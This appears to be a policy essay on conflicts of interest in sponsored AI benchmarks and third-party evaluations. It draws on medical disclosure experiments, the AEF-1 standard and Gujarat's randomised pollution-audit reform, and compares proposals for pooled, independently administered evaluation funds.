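Errors in benchmarks can take a long time to surface, even when a computer does the marking. Epoch AI announced the serious faults in FrontierMath about 18 months after it introduced the benchmark. When a bond defaults, investors learn that something was wrong, but if an AI model's score is three points too high, customers may only find the model slightly disappointing. In the terms of the credit-rating model, the expected damage to the benchmark builder's reputation is therefore low. The AI market is also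 booming, with many new customers who can't test models themselves. All of this points towards inflated scores, although the credit-rating model was designed for bonds and doesn't allow for cheap reruns by competitors.

We can't use a risk ratio of 1.27, a fifth of a rating category or 140 places in a ranking to estimate how many points a sponsor might gain on a coding test. We can't even be sure that sponsorship would bias every benchmark in the sponsor's favor, as S&P's good record against an investor-paid agency shows.

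Researchers could measure the effect in AI directly. Following Oostrom, they could check whether, for example, OpenAI's model leads Google's by more on benchmarks that OpenAI paid for. They would have to compare benchmarks of the same skill, because a lab is likely to fund tests of whatever it is working on. Following Chirikov, they could check whether labs rise faster on a leaderboard after becoming its customers than on other leaderboards. They would need the contract dates, which Russian universities have to publish but AI companies don't. The sample would also be small, so only a large effect would stand out from chance. Baack and colleagues covered 11 developers, fewer than half the number of universities in Chirikov's study.

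## How readers treat a sponsored result, and what disclosure changes

Medicine's experience with sponsored research gives readers good reason to be cautious about a benchmark's scores when they learn that a lab paid for it. But readers usually can't tell whether a particular builder did anything wrong, so they discount the work of careful and careless builders by about the same amount.

### What a sponsor costs an honest builder

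Suppose a hospital is considering an AI model for diagnosis and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. It then reads a favourable benchmark report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

**Chance that the model is good = (p × g) ÷ (p × g + (1 − p) × b)**

Here p is the chance the hospital gave the model of being good before reading the report, g is how often good models get favourable reports, and b is how often bad models do. Suppose p is 50%, g is 90% and b is 10%. Of 100 such models, 45 good ones and five bad ones get favourable reports, so after reading a favourable report the hospital should be 90% confident that the model is good.

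If the hospital learns that the model's developer paid for the benchmark, it may suspect that bad models get favourable reports 40% of the time. It would then expect 20 bad models with favourable reports alongside the 45 good ones, so a favourable report would raise its confidence that the model is good to only 69%.

The 40% figure is an assumption, but it roughly fits the evidence from medicine. It raises favourable reports from 50 to 65 in every 100, a ratio of 1.3, close to the 1.27 that Lundh and colleagues found for drug and device trials. If companies mostly sponsor trials of products that really are better, the right discount would be smaller.

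The hospital discounts an honest builder's favourable reports by the same amount. Those reports are right 90% of the time, but the hospital can't see how the builder works, so it still puts the figure at 69%. If the hospital wants to be 80% sure before buying, it will turn down a good model or pay for another test.

More reports can make up for the discount. A favourable report multiplies the odds that the model is good by 9 if it is unsponsored and by 2.25 if it is sponsored. Two favourable sponsored reports would raise the hospital's confidence in the model to 84%, and three would raise it to 92%. This works only if the reports are independent, and three benchmarks paid for by the same lab might not be.

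Sponsorship makes an unfavourable result much less suspect than a favourable one. After an unfavourable report, the hospital's confidence in the model falls to 10% if the report has no sponsor and to 14% if it has one. xAI's payment therefore gave readers little reason to doubt the poor score that Epoch AI published for Grok 4.

Secret sponsorship also hurts builders who have no sponsor. Suppose the hospital knows that half of all builders secretly take money from the labs whose models they test, but not which ones. It would then assume that a bad model has a 25% chance of getting a favourable report, and a favourable report from any builder would make it 78% confident that the model is good. If every builder had to disclose, that confidence would be 90% for a report from an independent builder and 69% for one from a sponsored builder. Sponsored builders therefore have a reason to hide their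 funding, which is a good argument against making disclosure voluntary.

Disclosing safeguards along with the funding can win back some trust. If the hospital believed the safeguards kept the share of bad models that get favourable reports down to 15%, a favourable report would raise its confidence that the model is good to 86%. That assumes readers respond to safeguards, and experiments suggest they often don't.

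### Experiments with doctors, reviewers and the public

The best-known experiment is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, which Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012. They sent 503 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary said a drug company had funded it, said the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded it, or didn't mention funding.

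Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company, rather than the NIH, had funded its trial (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). For example, if half the doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about a third would after the same trial with company funding. Mentioning company funding, rather than not mentioning funding at all, also lowered their confidence in the results (odds ratio 0.71) and their rating of the trial's rigour (0.63), even though the described methods were the same.

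The doctors were much more willing to prescribe after a high-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one (odds ratio 3.07). But company funding lowered their trust in a trial about as much when it was rigorous as when it was weak. That seems unfair to companies that run good trials, but the doctors may have been partly right, because a well-run trial can still mislead if the company has left its other trials unpublished. The study measured what doctors said they would do with imaginary drugs, and nearly half of those approached didn't answer.

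A larger experiment with real papers found no evidence that disclosure lowered reviewers' ratings. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John and colleagues randomly decided which reviewers at a medical journal would see the authors' conflict of interest disclosures. Across 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts, the average quality ratings in the two groups were 2.70 and 2.74 out of 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

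A reviewer with a whole manuscript to judge may give little attention to a separate disclosure form, whereas the doctors in Kesselheim's study read a short summary that clearly named the funder. A prominent funding notice on a benchmark may make readers too suspicious of good work, and one in an appendix may have no effect.

Members of the public appear to react more strongly than doctors. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), Besley and colleagues asked Americans about research into the health risks of foods. Each participant judged one of 15 research partnerships, which were different combinations of a university, a government agency, an advocacy group and a large food company. When the partnership included the company, 77% of participants had something negative to say about it, compared with 28% when it didn't, and adding respected partners did not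 remove these concerns.

A 2019 follow-up by Besley and colleagues, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence on the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Risk-Related Research*, tested whether safeguards restored people's sense that the research was fair, and found that they did little. This is discouraging for a benchmark builder that hopes to take a lab's money and regain trust through good procedures. But a hospital about to spend millions on an AI system has more reason to study a benchmark's safeguards than someone reading a short description of a food study, and it can hire someone who understands them.

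No published experiment seems to have varied the sponsor of an AI benchmark and measured how much readers trust the score. Journalists have noticed doubts, though. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that there are many questions about the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by showing the same table of scores to people who buy AI systems and randomly changing the funder and the safeguards described beneath it.

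### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 students play a game in which some guessed how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and sent the guessers a suggestion. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

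Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid more when guessers guessed high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 when the conflict was secret, and they earned less.

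Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, and those who have disclosed a conflict may feel less obliged to be fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) reports similar effects in later experiments. But *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could avoid a conflict, having to disclose it led many to avoid it and give better advice.

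If a program does the marking, a benchmark builder has less freedom than the student advisers did. Builders also have a reputation to protect, which the students did not, because they hope to publish again. The warning applies more to human judges, disputed answers and the wording of a report, where a builder who has disclosed its sponsor might feel free to be a little generous to it. Disclosure should therefore come with scoring rules that leave the builder few such choices.

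### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has written detailed rules for independent evaluations, called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates version 1 to 4 December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, Transluce, RAND and the Princeton project that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and notes that the EU AI Office has endorsed key parts of the rules.

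AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, so the same organisation could meet it for one report and not for another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes its conditions on access, resources, autonomy and methods. The numbered clauses in the table deal with conflicts of interest, and the right-hand column applies each one to a sponsored benchmark.

| AEF-1 condition | What it requires | For a sponsored benchmark |
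|---|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended questions to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings | Easy to meet for a released model, but an unreleased one requires the lab's cooperation |
| Resources | Enough computing for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time | Free model use from a lab can help, but creates a dependence |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results | The sponsor can't choose the questions, weights or headline score |
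| Transparent methods | Openness about how the evaluator carried out the tests | The builder publishes its settings and scoring rules, even if the questions are secret |
| Control (2.2) | The system provider has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The tested company doesn't own or run the builder |
| Policy (2.3) | The evaluator publishes and implements a conflict of interest policy | Readers can check the builder's conduct against its own rules |
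| Disclosure (2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The builder names its sponsor |

The evaluator completes a checklist for clause 2.4. One part covers shares in AI companies and any shares that the tested company's competitors hold in the evaluator. Another covers whether staff on the evaluation also work for the tested company or a direct competitor.

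AEF-1 doesn't seem to prohibit payment. Transluce's policy, written to satisfy clause 2.3, allows paid evaluations. It is harder to say how much of an evaluator's income has to come from one lab before it amounts to "financial control", and a benchmark company with a few large customers would need to know. Clause 2.4 is easier to apply. A builder couldn't meet it under a contract that lets the sponsor keep its name secret, as Epoch AI's original contract with OpenAI did.

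Adan and colleagues checked eight AI evaluations involving African evaluators against AEF-1 and found that none documented all the minimum conditions. They note that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. The two that came closest, on speech recognition in Uganda and sentiment analysis in South Africa, fell short because of limited funding, and no lab had interfered with either. Failing AEF-1 is therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly for a small group that can't afford the computing or the paperwork.

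Their study also distinguishes funding by how much control the evaluator has over it, which would be useful in any disclosure. They treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, but free credits from a model provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. Uhura, a benchmark of African languages, used free credits from OpenAI to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of its authors were affiliated with a model provider. Its readers would want to know whether OpenAI could have withdrawn the credits halfway through.

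The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026, sets stricter conditions for evaluators that work inside labs. It has more than 100 signatories, including the chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, and "other significant commercial business" with them. It also calls for funding that would continue if a lab disliked the results. The letter doesn't cover public leaderboards, but a ranking company that sells private testing to labs would struggle to meet the condition on other business.

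### How evaluators judge their own conflicts

Clause 2.3 leaves a lot to each evaluator's own policy. Under a test in METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the work, then ask whether publishing all of it would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

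The test is good because it treats lost trust as a harm even if nobody's judgment has changed. In the hospital example, a fall in confidence from 90% to 69% would surely count as material. Writing down the details also makes it harder to dismiss a conflict as vague or unimportant.

But METR applies the test itself, and people tend to think well of their own colleagues. It could occasionally show a few outsiders a written description and ask for their judgment. It would have to choose them carefully, because the public's reaction to the food company suggests that a random sample might reject nearly any industry tie. The quoted passage is also about staff conflicts, while some of the most serious doubts about evaluators concern their donors or their need for continued access to the labs.

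Confidentiality can also limit what an evaluator discloses. METR's policy (2026) assigns information, including details of funding and relationships with labs, to six levels ranging from public to "internally siloed". There are good reasons to protect a lab's secrets or a donor's privacy. But readers can't apply the reasonable-person test to a relationship they don't know about, so an evaluator should at least say when it has withheld one.

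Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and the organisation generally asks its clients for the market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and won't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation.

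These rules make Apollo's income easy to interpret, because a fee at the market price pays for a defined piece of work, while a large unrestricted grant from the same lab might look like a reward for past favorable treatment. But the rules don't remove the incentive to please a lab in the hope of another contract.

Transluce combines recusal with disclosure. It bars people from evaluating a lab's systems if they work for the lab or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. For paid evaluations, it also requires the lab to disclose the payment, including when the lab presents the results to a regulator. This disclosure rule would also work well for benchmarks, because far more people read a lab's announcement than the benchmark builder's methods page.

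### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes that other fields closed long ago. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and hardly engages with research on conflicts of interest outside AI, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the subject in about one page.

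The most convincing criticism is that the AEF-1 checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the tested company or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or is considering a job offer from it. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper, and the ICMJE's disclosure form goes back 36 months.

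Disclosure checklists can miss ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company in autumn 2026, and METR still answered "No" to simultaneous employment on its checklist. METR evidently did tell readers about the talks, because Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosure section. Another researcher had left OpenAI for METR and was credited in a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

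AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should cover both cases, but its specific question is too narrow, and people filling in a form tend to answer the question as written. Adding "or in the past four years, or in discussions about future work" would fix most of the problem.

Bak-Coleman also points out that clause 2.2 bars control by the tested company but not by its competitors. As worded, it would let OpenAI control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, or vice versa, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shares. The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap for embedded evaluators by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

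Goodfire, the essay's real example, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't stop it from assessing OpenAI.

Disclosure seems enough for a small stake, but control by a competitor should be disqualifying. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have an intermediate rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may take part but may not vote on the affected recommendations. A benchmark builder could similarly let an expert with such ties write questions but not rule on disputed answers. Competitors' involvement matters even more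 for benchmarks than for safety reports, because lowering one lab's score improves its rivals' relative standing.

Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse or dependent but has gaps in its coverage of other ties to family and friends. In the essay's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in a lab to his sister before assessing it, and no specific question on the checklist would catch this. A question about shares also wouldn't reveal a spouse's board seat, such as Paul Christiano's at OpenAI's foundation. Siblings and spouses' jobs would be easy to add to the checklist. Friendships are harder, because a rule that covered every friend in such a small field would produce long lists that nobody read.

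The essay also criticises AEF-1 for allowing donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Its rule on control applies to the tested company, not to a donor who owns shares in that company. The general disclosure duty might cover a very large donor with heavy investments in AI, but an evaluator could reasonably conclude that it doesn't. It would make sense for an evaluator to name every donor who provides more than, say, 10% of its income and ask each to declare any large holdings in AI companies. The evaluator can't verify the answers, but it can publish them or report that a donor refused to answer.

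Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation, which is true of any disclosure rule.

These loopholes don't establish Bak-Coleman's broader charge that the evaluations are "clearly captured". A checklist can miss a conflict that had no effect on the work, and METR published the job talks even though the checklist didn't require it. Medical journals' rules don't fully solve the problem either, since they mostly require authors to disclose conflicts rather than avoid them, and the results of company-sponsored trials still favour the sponsors. But journal editors can demand a missing disclosure before they publish, while an AI evaluator fills in the AEF-1 checklist itself.

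### What a benchmark should disclose

Bansal and Maini proposed that companies which rank models publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their dealings with labs. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation and which contexts its results apply to. Medical journals ask what part the sponsor played in a study's design, its analysis and the decision to publish it.

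An acknowledgment of a lab's "support" does almost none of this. It gives readers a reason to distrust the score but no way to judge how much to distrust it. A better disclosure would cover five things.

| Item | What to state | What readers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Who gave money or free model use, how much, what share of the builder's income it was, and whether they can withdraw it | How much the builder could lose by displeasing a lab |
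| Ownership | Who owns the questions, the solutions and the scoring software | Who could later restrict the benchmark |
| Access | Which labs have which questions and solutions, since when, and what they may do with them | Whether one lab could practise while others couldn't |
| Publication rights | Who chooses the models and settings, and who can delay, edit or block a score | Whether bad results could be missing |
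| Dates | When the builder agreed to the terms, and when it told contributors and readers | Whether anyone relied on the benchmark without knowing |

The builder should also list relevant interests of the staff who write questions or settle disputes, including recent jobs, job offers and ties to competitors. For the university group with the medical benchmark, the whole statement could fit in one paragraph (the details are invented):

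> Lab A gave us $400,000 and free model use worth about $60,000, together 30% of our income this year. It cannot withdraw either before 2029. The university owns all 300 questions. Lab A has 50 of them, with answers, for practice, and we have published the same 50 for everyone. No lab has the other 250. We choose the models and settings and publish every completed run, and we need nobody's permission to do so. We signed the agreement on 3 March, told our question writers about it before they joined, and are publishing this statement with our first results. One of our doctors worked for Lab B until last year and has no part in marking.

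A suspicious reader can check some of this. Question writers could contradict the claim that the group told them about Lab A, and rival labs would complain if they couldn't get the practice questions. Publishing the contract, with the price removed if necessary, would also let readers check the terms on ownership and publication.

A short version of the disclosure should appear next to the score, with a link to the full statement, because the journal reviewers' ratings didn't change when they saw a separate disclosure form. The lab should repeat the short version wherever it advertises the result.

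When a payment is disclosed matters because late disclosure makes readers wonder what else the builder kept from them. If the hospital learns of Lab A's payment only after the results come out, it might raise its estimate of how often bad models get favourable reports from 40% to 60%. Its confidence in a good score would then be 60% instead of 69%, with every other term unchanged.

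## Letting companies pay without letting them choose the tester

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Another remedy is to have companies pay into a pooled fund that hires the tester. Suppose Lab A pays into the fund each year, and the fund hires the university group to build its medical benchmark. The group has much less reason to please Lab A, because Lab A doesn't decide whether the fund hires the group again.

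If AI companies pay for tests of their own models, someone else has to decide how to collect the money, what to pay the tester, which tester to use, how to check its work and what to publish. Control over even one of these decisions may be enough for a company to undermine the test's independence. For example, a company that can't choose its tester can still hide a bad score if it controls publication, or put pressure on the testing fund if it can stop paying after a bad score.

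### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. Plants had been paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

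The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
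- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit.

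Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also reduced the average understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors. If benchmark builders respond similarly, changing their terms of work may do more than searching for people with no ties to the industry.

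Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This result is less secure than the one on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. In over 70% of cases where the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off. A lab that gets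 an accurate but poor score risks only losing customers.

### Which part did the work?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. So the experiment can't show that pooled payment would have worked by itself, and the researchers doubt that it would. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if the pool paid. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could take both the flat fee and a bribe. With rechecks alone, auditors would still hope for repeat business from the plants they audited.

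There is some evidence on individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. They support checking auditors and rewarding accuracy, but they are not evidence for pooling the money. An AI fund that collected fees from labs but never rechecked a score would leave out the parts with the best separate evidence.

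The pool also differed from the ones people propose for AI. Its money was raised for the study, so plants under the new system didn't pay for their audits. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether companies that pay into a pool eventually find ways to influence it.

Gujarat's permanent scheme comes closer. 3ie, which helped fund the study, says the regulator approved changes in 2012. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a plant. Industries pay a fixed cost. J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits have stayed accurate, and Duflo and colleagues had warned that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

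### A research institute with two opposed sponsors

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used industry money for much longer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of exhaust fumes. The institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) explains that impartial science that people would trust was needed. Carmakers had a reason to find little harm, and the EPA had a reason to find support for its rules.

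The EPA provides half of the Health Effects Institute's core funds, according to the agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, which suggests a core budget of around $10 million a year. One committee at the institute oversees the research and another reviews the results. The committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026).

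In the late 1990s the institute agreed to reanalyze two American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the studies and wanted the data. The results, published in 2000, largely confirmed the findings even though they supported stricter pollution rules, which is good evidence that industry money didn't control the result.

It probably helps that the two sponsors want different things, because each would notice if the institute favoured the other. If AI labs were the only sponsors, they would watch one another as rivals, but none would have an interest in bad news about the whole industry.

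The institute started slowly. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US Congress's audit office, found that it had 49 projects costing an estimated $15 million and had completed only four. The Health Effects Institute says it published 17 major reports in 2025. But half of its core funding still comes from one government agency, the EPA, and a change of policy there could seriously damage it. HigherGov, a database of public contracts and grants, currently lists an EPA award towards the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030.

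### Tests paid for by insurers

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they want accurate ratings and have no reason to favour a carmaker. The institute normally buys its cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. Meta did something similar with an AI benchmark when it listed a customised Llama 4 model on Arena. For some tests, the institute accepts manufacturers' own results and checks them by repeating a sample of the tests.

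Independent funding hasn't stopped carmakers from designing for the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the driver's front corner hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too. An independently funded AI benchmark would also need money for new versions.

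Hospitals, banks and other large buyers of AI bear some of the cost when a model fails, so their interests are similar to car insurers'. But when one hospital pays for a benchmark, every other hospital benefits for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Car insurers overcame this problem by sharing the cost of one institute. Insurers that cover AI failures might be better funders than the buyers.

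### Rivals who agreed on a benchmark

In the 1980s computer makers advertised how fast their machines ran a test based on bank transactions. Each company ran its own version and could leave out inconvenient requirements. Eight of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council in 1988 to write common tests. The council came to require companies to publish a detailed report with each result, including the price of the system, and to have the result checked by an auditor the council had certified. Competitors can challenge a result after publication.

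The tested company still hires and pays the auditor. The council relies on certification, published details and suspicious rivals to keep that auditor honest.

A 1993 dispute tested this arrangement. The Standish Group, a research firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its benchmark score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules. The council then banned features that exist only for the benchmark, and Oracle withdrew its results. Oracle's rivals understood the test well enough to see what such a feature did and had a commercial reason to object.

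The council was much less able to deal with practices that suited all its members. A company could run the test many times in private and submit only its best result, much as labs can on Arena. Customers and small firms outside the council had little say in its rules.

### The board that would have assigned credit raters

Issuers pay for most credit ratings, which can tempt agencies to rate generously. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency first rated a complex security. A new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would have assigned the agency instead. Issuers could have bought further ratings but couldn't have avoided the assigned one.

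The final law, the Dodd–Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but never created the board. Opponents argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as approved by the government. The crisis that had made the reform popular was also several years old by the time the SEC finished its study.

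The objection about guaranteed work is reasonable. Gujarat addressed it by paying accurate auditors more, which was possible because an engineer could repeat a pollution reading within days. A bond may take years to default, so the board would have needed years to learn which rating agencies were good. A benchmark score is more like a pollution reading, because another team can rerun the test once it has the model and the questions.

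Full separation of payer and tester seems rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

### MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry already has shared bodies, such as MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that resembles the computer makers' council. It runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that mostly measure how fast computer systems train or run AI models. Companies run the tests themselves under common rules, and other participants review the submissions before publication.

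In December 2024 MLCommons also released AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons kept half of the 24,000 prompts hidden and set aside the rest for practice. No single lab owned the questions, which answers some of the worries about FrontierMath. But companies that make models helped to design the test. They brought useful expertise and had a shared interest in standards that their products could meet.

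The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That October it announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The fund gives research grants, including for new ways to evaluate models. Pooling the money keeps researchers from depending on a single company. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but the Forum, the companies' own association, took over in 2025.

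The AI Safety Fund also doesn't assign testers to labs. In its report on third-party assessments, the Forum lets developers decide when to bring in an outside assessor and how deep the assessment should go.

### Plans for a pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that labs pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them so that nobody worked with the same lab for too long. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

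At the spending levels of the time, each leading company would have contributed an estimated $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would fund 20 benchmarks for a year at the illustrative cost of $500,000 each. The plan was meant for safety assessments, but a very small levy of this kind could also pay for many benchmarks.

Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, so the fund would depend on companies volunteering to pay. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes compulsory fees instead. One public body would decide who was qualified to test AI systems. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, and a committee whose members served fixed terms under conflict-of-interest rules would oversee assignments. A lab could object to a tester that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

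Testers would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would pay them for completing it, whatever they found. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward favorable ones. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks, and neither the companies nor the original testers could veto them.

Two of the precedents that the paper cites are only partial, because the pooled fees pay for checking the original test while the tested company still controls the test itself. US drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they still run the trials that the FDA reviews. Fees from US public companies support the board that oversees their auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor.

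The proposed publication rules don't suit benchmarks well either. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, while the public would get a statement of assurance and anonymous, combined results. That may be right for a report full of security details, but readers of a benchmark need to know which model got which score.

Compulsory fees would need a law. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets the state approve independent verification organisations, but it doesn't require labs to use them. The paper comes from people at organisations that work on AI evaluation, and the plan would give that field a steady income.

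### Anthropic pays Accenture

While these plans were still proposals, Anthropic hired an evaluator itself. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, test their safeguards and look for weaknesses. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this kind of capacity. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

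*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The company said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could survive losing this contract far more easily than a small nonprofit. But it also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. If it published an alarming report about Claude, it might have to explain to its own clients why it had recommended the product. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture differs in that it buys from Anthropic as well as selling to it, but like Andersen, it has business to protect besides the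 audit.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also described work with SecureBio and with METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay. Using several evaluators with different funding is better than relying on Accenture alone, but Anthropic chose all of them.

The table compares the agreement with the two proposed funds.

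| Decision | Koivula and Tlaie's fund | *Key Institutional Considerations* | Anthropic and Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the money | An independent nonprofit, from willing companies | A separate administrator, under a law | Nobody: Anthropic pays directly |
| Who sets the tester's pay | The fund, presumably | The administrator, after comparing bids | The two companies |
| Who picks the tester | The fund, with rotation | The administrator, under a committee's oversight | Anthropic |
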